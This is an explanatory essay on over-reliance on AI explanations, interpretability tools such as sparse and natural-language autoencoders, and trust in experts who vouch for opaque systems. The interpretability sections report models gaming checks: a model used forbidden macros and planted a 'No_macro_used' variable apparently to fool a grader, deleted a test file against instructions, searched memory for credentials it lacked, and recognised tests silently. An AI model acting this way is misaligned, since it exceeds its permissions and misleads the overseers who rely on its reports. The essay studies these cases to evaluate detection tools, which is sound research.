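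In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues studied why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance on AI. In their experiments, people solved mazes with advice from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. For example, anyone can see whether a line drawn through a complicated maze crosses a wall. A written description of the route might take longer to check than finding another way out.

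Sources can make factual answers easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues used general knowledge questions to test this. Explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources encouraged people to rely on the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This fits the finding that people reading moral reasoning notice contradictions much more often than missing steps.

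A cited source helps only if it supports the answer and someone reads it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A summary may also draw attention away from the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), one group checked AI answers against a document, and another group also saw an explanation from a language model. The explanation made people more likely to accept the answers and to trust the AI, although they did not say they trusted the explanation more than the document.

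A better layout can make reasoning traces easier to follow. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned long traces into interactive diagrams that group the steps and let readers open the original text. Eighteen people understood the model's written reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, when they used the diagrams than when they read the raw text. But a trace that readers understand may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and the study doesn't show whether the diagrams would help people reject wrong answers.

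Readers might do better if they are asked to look for something specific rather than for anything wrong. Park and colleagues tested language models as checkers and found that how often the models detected missing steps depended heavily on the instructions.

| Instructions to the checker | Missing steps found | False alarms | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% | 11 |
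| Look for errors from a list of types | 79% | 20% | 59 |
| Look for missing steps | 90% | 50% | 40 |

The list helped the checkers tell good reasoning from bad, while the instruction to look only for missing steps also made them object to a lot of good reasoning. People might respond similarly, but the experiment with 800 participants did not test different instructions.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such methods, known as cognitive forcing, including asking people to decide first. They found that these methods could reduce over-reliance but required extra effort. For example, a radiologist who has written down her own reading has to notice when the AI disagrees, and can ask why.

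However, a model's reasoning can still influence people who decide first. Everyone in the hiring experiment made a prediction before seeing the model's recommendation, and those who then saw its reasoning agreed with the recommendation more often. The effect might have been larger if they had not decided first, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

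## Testing an interpretability finding

Interpretability tools work from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, so they might reveal influences that feature attributions and reasoning traces leave out. But someone still has to turn thousands of numbers into a claim such as "the model has already chosen its rhyme", and that claim can be as plausible and unfaithful as any other explanation.

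### What the tools do

At every token, each layer of a large language model computes a list of several thousand numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the network represents many things as overlapping combinations of the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a second, simpler network that rebuilds the list h from a few patterns:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

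Each d is a fixed pattern, each a is the strength of that pattern in this case, and b is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of patterns, but training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers call the patterns features, although they are part of the network's internal state, not inputs such as income. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at passages where it is especially strong. If the passages are all about football, the label will probably be "football".

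An attribution graph uses such features to trace how a model produced a particular output. Arrows show the estimated effect of each feature on later features and on the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it affected the answer more than the tool's result did. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it used the tool.

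An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for instance because they gave the original model an instruction that the oracle cannot see. The method's weakness is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings could move their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction.

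A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

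FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Reading activations and changing them

Reading activations can show that a network holds some information, but not that the network uses it. A network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays may represent a patient's sex, because sex affects the shape of the image, without using it in its diagnosis. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers need to change the activations or the input and see whether the output changes. An attribution graph estimates effects without making such a change, so it needs the same check.

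One way to change activations is activation patching, which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, explain in detail. Researchers run a network on two prompts, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and calculate

effect = score with the copied activations − score without them

Suppose the first prompt asks which city has the Eiffel Tower and the second asks which has the Colosseum. The score measures how strongly the model favours Paris over Rome, and it is +6 for the first prompt and −4 for the second. If copying one component raises the second score to +1, the effect is 5 points, half the 10-point difference between the prompts. The component evidently carries some of the information about the landmark, and other parts of the network probably carry the rest.

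In steering, a related method, researchers add a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it runs. A large enough change will disturb the output whatever the pattern represents, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of a random pattern of the same size.

### Tracing a rhyme and a sum

Some of the strongest evidence that these tools can reveal a process comes from a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to examine the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green" instead,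 it ended the line with "green". The final word changed as expected, which is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme.

Another of their graphs showed how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. A written explanation can get this kind of process information wrong.

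The researchers said that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are successes from a larger set. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so a graph for 36 + 59 does not establish that the model adds seven-digit numbers in the same way.

### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, studied the carrot couplet again using a natural-language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. Its description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then steered the model with the difference between the two activations.

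This worked roughly half the time, and the new lines usually ended in "mouse" or "house". But when the researchers replaced the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The description therefore captured something the model used, but not everything that determined the rhyme.

Perhaps any pattern to do with mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but Opus 4.6's background instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with random patterns, although the edit contained no instruction to do so.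 However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Descriptions also helped researchers diagnose why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote any of it. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which are independent evidence for the explanation.

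Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that Claude recognises tests without saying so. These signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. That contrast is more informative than the percentages, because the researchers counted a transcript as showing signs of test awareness if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested it. The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected test awareness less often than the model openly mentioned being tested.

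### Reasoning that the text left out

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a case where the model's activations seemed to reveal something absent from its text. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, small programs that automate steps. It used macros anyway, and added a line at the top of its script setting an unused variable, No_macro_used, to True. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, but descriptions of its activations at that line called the variable a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

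If the descriptions are right, they give Anthropic a reason to distrust the model's other signs of compliance. But the verbalizer is itself a language model and might have made the inference on its own, just as a person who saw that variable in a script full of macros would suspect an attempt to fool a checker. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote.

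In a similar case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. Descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no sparse-autoencoder feature for it. They trusted the descriptions because the mentions were so persistent, and suggested that their sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is possible, but the model's prompt included the information that most of its reward depended on making failing tests pass, so some of the descriptions may just reflect the prompt.

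All these results come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Outsiders cannot read Claude's activations, so they cannot repeat the studies in full, but they can test the same methods on open-weight models, for which Anthropic has released several natural-language autoencoders.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading activations helps explain a model's ordinary mistakes. They worked at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, but studied open-weight models from other developers. The randomNum example, in which two parameter names misled Gemma-3-27B, comes from their study.

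An automated system called CHIVE found that cause. It collected 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour in the responses. Opus then edited the prompts to find the cause of each behaviour, usually running 10 to 15 experiments per behaviour, and further checks removed unclear or unrepeatable cases. The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

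A language model read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times. The table gives its AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
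| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two made Gemini perform much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more consultations did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings.

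The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The autoencoder's descriptions mostly made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

Sometimes this was the right conclusion. Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, even though MiniLM cannot generate text. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished between models that can generate text and models that cannot. The predictor correctly became more confident that reminding Gemma to choose a model that could reply in natural language would not help.

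In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and Gemma stopped choosing it when the researchers changed that setting. The predictor had wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer, because descriptions of Gemma's activations referred to famous streamers.

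The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the first caused the second. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions that the predictor used stated the cause for three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions at every token raised this to 1.2%.

### What the negative result covers

The study excluded steering, patching and any other method that changes a model. This was fair, because a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. But the study therefore does not count against Lindsey's suppression of "rabbit" features or other evidence from interventions.

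The transcript was also a strong baseline, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than the models it was judging. People might learn more from the tools, but the study did not test this. Researchers also do not know the highest score anyone could achieve without running the edits.

The same kinds of tool have helped in auditing exercises, where researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and an auditor tries to find it. For example, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to conceal a word with the original models, and recovered the word in most cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that hidden behaviours are easier to spot because they add something to the activations that is not in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt and is hard to tell apart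 from everything else there.

Supporters also defend natural-language autoencoders as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. This is a reasonable use of an unreliable tool, but such hypotheses may be easy to generate without it. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the original autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A developer with a list of plausible causes mainly needs to know which is right, and CHIVE's investigations determined this for about $2 each.

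The tools are most valuable where researchers cannot make a clean edit to the prompt, for instance when they want to know whether a model's unspoken awareness of a test changed its behaviour. CHIVE did not examine such cases, but its result is a reason for caution in them, because a tool that cannot identify a known cause deserves less trust in finding one that researchers don't know.

Later work suggests that descriptions are better at revealing what a model represents than why it acts as it does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But improvements to the autoencoder made no difference on the task of telling whether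 a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the writers' attributes much more accurately from the text than Qwen did from the descriptions, so a stronger model reading the text may sometimes be more useful than an interpretability tool.

The model itself is another possible source of causal information. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the training improved predictions even on kinds of prompt the models had not seen. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well. The models had learned about their behaviour, but there was no sign that they could observe their own workings.

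### Labels and descriptions that sound right

A feature's label summarises the passages where the feature is strong, so it may not predict what happens when researchers change the feature's strength. Anthropic studied a transcript in which Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening the feature reduced the search, contrary to what the label might suggest, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model then tried ordinary ways to finish the task. Researchers could have found this pattern only by intervening on the feature.

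Descriptions in full sentences can be even more persuasive, but many of their details are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions from four natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text the model had read or had no support in it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three other names.

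Yet the same descriptions were informative enough that a language model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims may also be correct. For example, the first line of the couplet contains no rabbit, but a description that mentions one is right about what the model will write.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens. They found that general claims were more often true than specific ones, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones. The advice is sensible, but they could check it only for claims about the text. Nobody knows whether it works equally well for claims about a model's reasoning.

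Better training may reduce the errors. In a short final stage of training, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer for true claims about the text, which made its claims substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

### How much a reconstruction explains

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully, so an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the description is faithful. Similarly, friends who call a very tall man "Tiny" know exactly who is meant, even though the nickname would mislead anyone who took it literally.

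An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection. Researchers first trained an autoencoder on implausible statements about what a model might be thinking. The autoencoder later rebuilt activations almost as accurately as ordinary ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Lek and colleagues likewise found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, though the descriptions also became more informative. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately.

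Even a truthful description may omit what matters. Imagine that a lending model's activations vary in two independent ways, with a variance of 9 for the applicant's finances and 1 for her religion. A description that captures her finances perfectly and says nothing about religion has an FVE of

1 − 1/10 = 0.9

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9 means that the description accounts for 90% of the variation in the activations. It doesn't mean that the description explains 90% of the model's decisions, because a decision could depend entirely on the remaining 10% of the variation.

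### Simpler methods and conflicting results

A tool can find something real and still be less useful than a simpler method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported comparing two kinds of classifier for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. One kind used sparse-autoencoder features, and the other was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe worked better on new kinds of prompt, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

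This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something researchers can already define and label, but weaker evidence against using them to explore a model, because a probe can only find what someone has trained it to find. Google did not abandon sparse autoencoders, and later in 2025 it published the ones for Gemma that Karvonen and colleagues used.

Exploration is also difficult in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or individual words (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). One remedy is to average the activations over a whole reply before looking for features. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while an averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. But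 averaging loses detail, and a language model could pick out the right reply from ten candidates 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with averaged ones.

Researchers who study the same behaviour can also reach conflicting conclusions. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. A single study of a large language model therefore needs independent confirmation, since specialists can disagree even about a network small enough to study thoroughly.

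Interventions do not remove this risk. The result of activation patching can depend on the second prompt, and measuring probabilities instead of the model's raw scores can change which components seem most important. Copied activations may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Lan and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with several sets of prompts and checking that the method finds nothing in a network with random weights.

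### Questions to ask about a finding

Before relying on a finding, a reader should ask whether researchers tested the cause by intervening, how many inputs they tried, what they compared the result with, and how much they left unexplained. The table applies these questions to four examples.

| Finding | Did an intervention test the cause? | How many inputs? | Compared with what? | What is left unexplained? |
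|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit" | Yes, steering with an edited description | One couplet | The model's usual rhyme | Why steering failed about half the time |
| Opus 4.6 chose even numbers for the reward | Yes, steering from "reward" to "penalty" | One prompt | Random patterns | Why the behaviour did not recur on the public service |
| Mythos Preview was trying to fool a grader | No | One transcript | Nothing reported for this case | Whether the apparent reasoning affected the script |
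| Parameter names misled Gemma | Yes, renaming them in the prompt | One program, 30 responses per version | The original program | How the names affected the calculation inside Gemma |

The number of inputs matters most when someone wants to generalise. If a feature matched its label in all 30 independent passages tested, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The researchers should also include some passages that they picked for a reason other than the feature being strong there.

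Suppose a supplier tells a bank that its lending model does not use religion, because a feature labelled "religion" is inactive when the model makes decisions. The bank should first check how often that feature is active on applications that mention religion. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may be inactive on some examples of its concept because another feature has absorbed them. The bank should then repeat the direct check used for a SHAP value of zero, by changing the stated religion on many applications, and also test the effect of indirect signs of religion, such as an applicant's name or school.

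## Relying on experts who have examined the system

Most people who rely on an opaque learned system will never test it by editing its inputs or looking at its activations. A patient whose scan goes through a neural network relies on a hospital, which relies on a supplier, which may have hired someone to do such tests. Delegated understanding means trusting a system because trusted experts have examined how it works. Whether it counts as process-based trust depends on what the experts know and how much of that knowledge reaches the user.

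### Knowing through someone else

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence of their own. For example, he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but he had not done the research. On his account, a layperson's belief is rational if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could not do the research, judge its quality or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

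Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows them.

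Hardwig also argues that a layperson can ask one expert about another, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. This condition matters for neural networks. If a hospital manager trusts a consultant who trusts the supplier's engineers, and the engineers are guessing, the manager's trust isn't based on anyone's understanding of the system.

More controversially, Hardwig says that the layperson's reasons are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the belief itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that experts depend on each other. Almassi's position seems more plausible in the case of a patient, who surely has more reason to think she has pneumonia once a good radiologist says so. But Hardwig is right that her belief gives other radiologists no further evidence, because it only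 repeats their colleague's opinion.

### Choosing whom to believe

Hardwig (1991) describes trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that laypeople can have good reasons to believe one expert over another, and discusses five kinds of evidence they can use. The table applies these kinds of evidence to a hospital whose two consultants disagree about a scan-reading network.

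| Evidence | What the hospital might notice | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One consultant answers every objection and the other does not | A practised speaker can seem better informed |
| Agreement from other experts | Most specialists side with one consultant | They may all be repeating the same source |
| Appraisals and credentials | One has stronger qualifications | The qualifications may not cover this kind of network |
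| Interests and biases | The supplier pays one of them | A whole field can share a bias |
| Track record | One has made correct predictions before | The hospital must be able to tell which were correct |

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when agreement between experts counts. Let H be the claim that the network ignores text markers on X-rays. If two experts, X and Y, both endorse H, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

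[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

Suppose the hospital initially thinks H is 50% likely, and that X would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 80%. If Y is equally accurate and ran his own tests, his agreement multiplies the odds by four again, and the probability rises to 94%. But if Y would have endorsed anything X endorsed, his agreement leaves the probability at 80%.

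Most second opinions fall in between. If Y read X's report critically, he might agree with her 90% of the time when she was right and 60% when she was wrong. If he agreed, the probability that she was right would then be about 86%. Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they use the same tools. Two consultants who both ran SHAP, for example, could both miss a bias that a developer had hidden from it.

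A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's technical mistakes. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a hospital should ask who paid for an examination of a network and whether the supplier could have stopped the findings from being published.

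Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, although laypeople usually cannot judge her claims when she makes them. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people could have checked the calculation in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can see whether it was right.

Neural networks are well suited to this kind of check because predictions about them can be tested much sooner. An expert who says that a network ignores text markers can predict that covering them will hardly ever change a reading. The hospital can cover the markers that afternoon and count how many readings change, even if nobody there understands how the expert reached her conclusion.

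### Feeling that one understands

Knowing that an expert understands something can make people feel that they understand it themselves. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this with invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. Participants read a description that did not explain the phenomenon, along with a statement that scientists did or did not understand it. They then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the average ratings for three of the four experiments.

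| Experiment | Participants | Scientists understand it | Scientists do not understand it | Scientists understand it but must keep it secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 2.42 | 1.79 | – |
| Second | 106 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.77 |
| Fourth | 257 | 2.10 | 1.90 | – |

The third experiment, with 244 people, tested whether participants were responding to social pressure or rating how understandable the phenomena were. If they were doing either, describing the phenomena as easy or hard to understand should have changed the effect, but it did not. In the fourth, the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded people that a description is not an explanation. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan report the predicted effect in China too, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

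The effect is small, and the low ratings show that most participants knew they did not understand the phenomena. But the scientists' knowledge should not have raised the ratings at all, because participants had learned none of it. The effect disappeared when the scientists had to keep their explanation secret, so it seems to depend on people feeling they could get the explanation if they wanted it.

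None of these experiments involved AI. If the effect also occurs with AI, hospital staff may feel they understand a network slightly better after hearing that the supplier's engineers understand it. Hardwig's layperson is better off because she knows she is relying on someone else's understanding. Staff can check whether they understand the network themselves by trying to name a case where it is likely to fail.

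### What the user's trust rests on

Lee and See, drawing on the organisational researcher Roderick Kramer, remark that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of a particular engineer's ability. This suggests that delegated understanding has no process basis. Education is evidence of the experts' performance, and regulation is evidence of their purpose because it gives them a reason to serve the public.

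If experts pass on only a verdict about a system, their examination does not help users predict how it will handle unusual cases. Suppose an expert examines a scan-reading network and tells a doctor only that it is safe. The doctor has learned nothing that would help her predict how it will read an unusual scan, just as if the expert had only measured the network's accuracy.

But suppose the expert adds that the network treats scans from portable machines as a sign of severe illness, because staff usually use those machines for patients who are too ill to move. The doctor can now predict that the network will overestimate how ill patients are if the main machine breaks down and everyone gets a portable scan. She believes the expert's explanation because of the expert's record and honesty, but her belief is about the network's process. Similarly, a sailor who trusts a chart relies on the surveyors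 for her beliefs about where the rocks are.

One way to tell whether the doctor's trust has a process basis is to ask what would change it. If she learned that the expert had made an honest mistake about portable machines, she would revise her predictions, even if the network's accuracy figures stayed the same. A doctor who had heard only the expert's verdict would have no such predictions to revise.

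Second-hand process information is more limited than the expert's own understanding. Lee and See note that indirect trust depends partly on whether people can connect the situations others have experienced with their own. A doctor at a children's hospital may not know whether a finding about adults' scans applies to her patients, and would have to ask the expert, who might be able to work it out.

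### Aircraft and medicines

Airline passengers rely on certifiers, who can examine the aircraft's design. Engineers know why each part has its shape and what load it should bear, and other engineers can check their calculations and test the part. Probably nobody understands every detail of an airliner, just as nobody could have done the whole physics experiment alone. But each part has someone who understands it, so every chain of trust can end with a person who has the evidence.

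Even when a system's design is readable, experts' understanding of it may not reach the people who need it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor led a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's engineers understood the program, but the company had left it out of the pilots' manual.

Experts who approve a medicine examine how researchers ran the trials, which patients benefited and what side effects they had, but they cannot say exactly how some drugs, such as lithium, work. Doctors who prescribe lithium therefore have second-hand trust based mainly on its performance. They also test patients' blood regularly, because a dose only slightly above the effective one can be poisonous.

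A neural network currently resembles the medicine more than the aircraft. Experts can report how well it did in tests and may have traced a few of its mechanisms, such as how a language model planned a rhyme. They cannot divide it into parts and name a person who understands each one.

The comparison with approved drugs is closest for a fixed network with one task, such as reading chest X-rays. Expert examination gives less reason to trust a general-purpose language model than an approved drug, because people use the model for tasks that nobody has tested and its developer may replace it within months. However, researchers can experiment on a network far more freely than on a patient, so its mechanisms may be easier to investigate than a drug's.

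### When nobody at the end fully understands

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists cannot rely on experts to vouch for opaque AI as they do for other instruments. Scientists often use instruments they do not understand. According to the view she describes, this is acceptable if someone else understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. People crossing a bridge, for example, trust its engineers and builders. But nobody, including the developers, fully understands how an opaque network works, so there is no such person to trust.

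Koskinen uses "trust" more narrowly than Lee and See. She holds that trust is suited only to agents who can take responsibility for their actions, and that people can merely rely on a machine. Her argument concerns accuracy and also the value judgements that an instrument's design can involve, such as whether a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. The designer of a conventional instrument can explain and defend these choices, but training a network may settle some of them without anyone having considered them.

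In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that requiring full understanding is too strict. Scientists do not fully understand how their own minds reach conclusions, so the requirement would rule out trusting them too. He adds that parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does even though they do not fully understand why the child does it. In his view, developers can take responsibility for an opaque system if they design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

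The comparison with scientists is a good argument against requiring complete understanding. The comparison with parents is less helpful, because a parent can pay for a broken window without knowing what the child will do next. Likewise, a supplier that accepts liability gives a hospital some evidence of its good intentions, but no information about the system's process.

Koskinen answered that someone must be able to explain, on request, what a system's classifications are based on. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters compares a network to a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. The neuroradiologist can point to plaques on the scan, her training and her record, and her colleagues accept these reasons although they cannot see what happened in her mind. Peters argues that developers can give similar reasons for a network's output if they test its explanations in several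 ways. He suggests that the degree of trust should depend on how much uncertainty remains.

Peters is right that partial understanding can be worth passing on, but some of the tests he recommends are weak. He says that agreement between LIME, SHAP and other methods can increase confidence in an explanation. But agreement between methods, like agreement between experts, provides little evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. He also suggests masking the features that a method highlights, which is a better test because it tests the network directly.

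One of Koskinen's examples shows how partial understanding can be useful. Researchers designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. They believe it works because classifiers label a picture by its most noticeable object, though this explanation is not certain. A security company could learn from the researchers that a sticker might fool its cameras, and could test this with a printer, even if neither the company nor the researchers understand the whole classifier.

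*Of opaque oracles* argues that scientists can rely on an opaque AI system without even a partial understanding of it, if trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability in the relevant context. Its example is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Duede also thinks that scientists can be justified in believing that opaque systems are reliable, but argues that their grounds are philosophically new.

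This is a good defence of second-hand trust based on performance, and it puts AlphaFold2 in the same position as lithium. But the defence depends on the tests covering the right cases. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists mostly use AlphaFold's predictions in further modelling and do experiments much later. A biologist studying an unusual protein needs to know whether the tests included similar ones.

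A user might also treat the AI, instead of a human, as the expert. Ross suggests in *AI and the expert* that the relationship between laypeople and experts could be a model for the ethical use of some opaque AI. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses the stronger view that the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons, and the objection that this encourages uncritical deference. The objection is serious when the user has information the AI lacks, like the participants in the hiring experiment who could see a candidate's personality rating. Deferring to an AI because it has been shown to be reliable is trust based on performance.

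### Where supply chains lose understanding

The people who examine a language model are often several companies away from those who use it. One company may train a general model, another adapt it to a particular kind of work, and a third build it into software that a hospital buys. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people working at different points in such supply chains, across 12 private organisations.

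Interviews showed that reliance can become poorly calibrated when people know little about the rest of the chain or when one party has much more power than another. Trust also depended on organisations' reputations and past relationships, which may reveal little about a particular model. Some parties relied on others without trusting them, because trust was not achievable for everyone. The interviews identified ways that links in the chain can fail but did not measure how often this happens.

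A company that relies on a model without trusting it can mislead its customers. Suppose a small software company uses a large developer's model because it has no affordable alternative. A hospital that buys the company's software may take this choice as a sign that the company examined the model and was satisfied. Each organization might assume that another had examined the model when none had.

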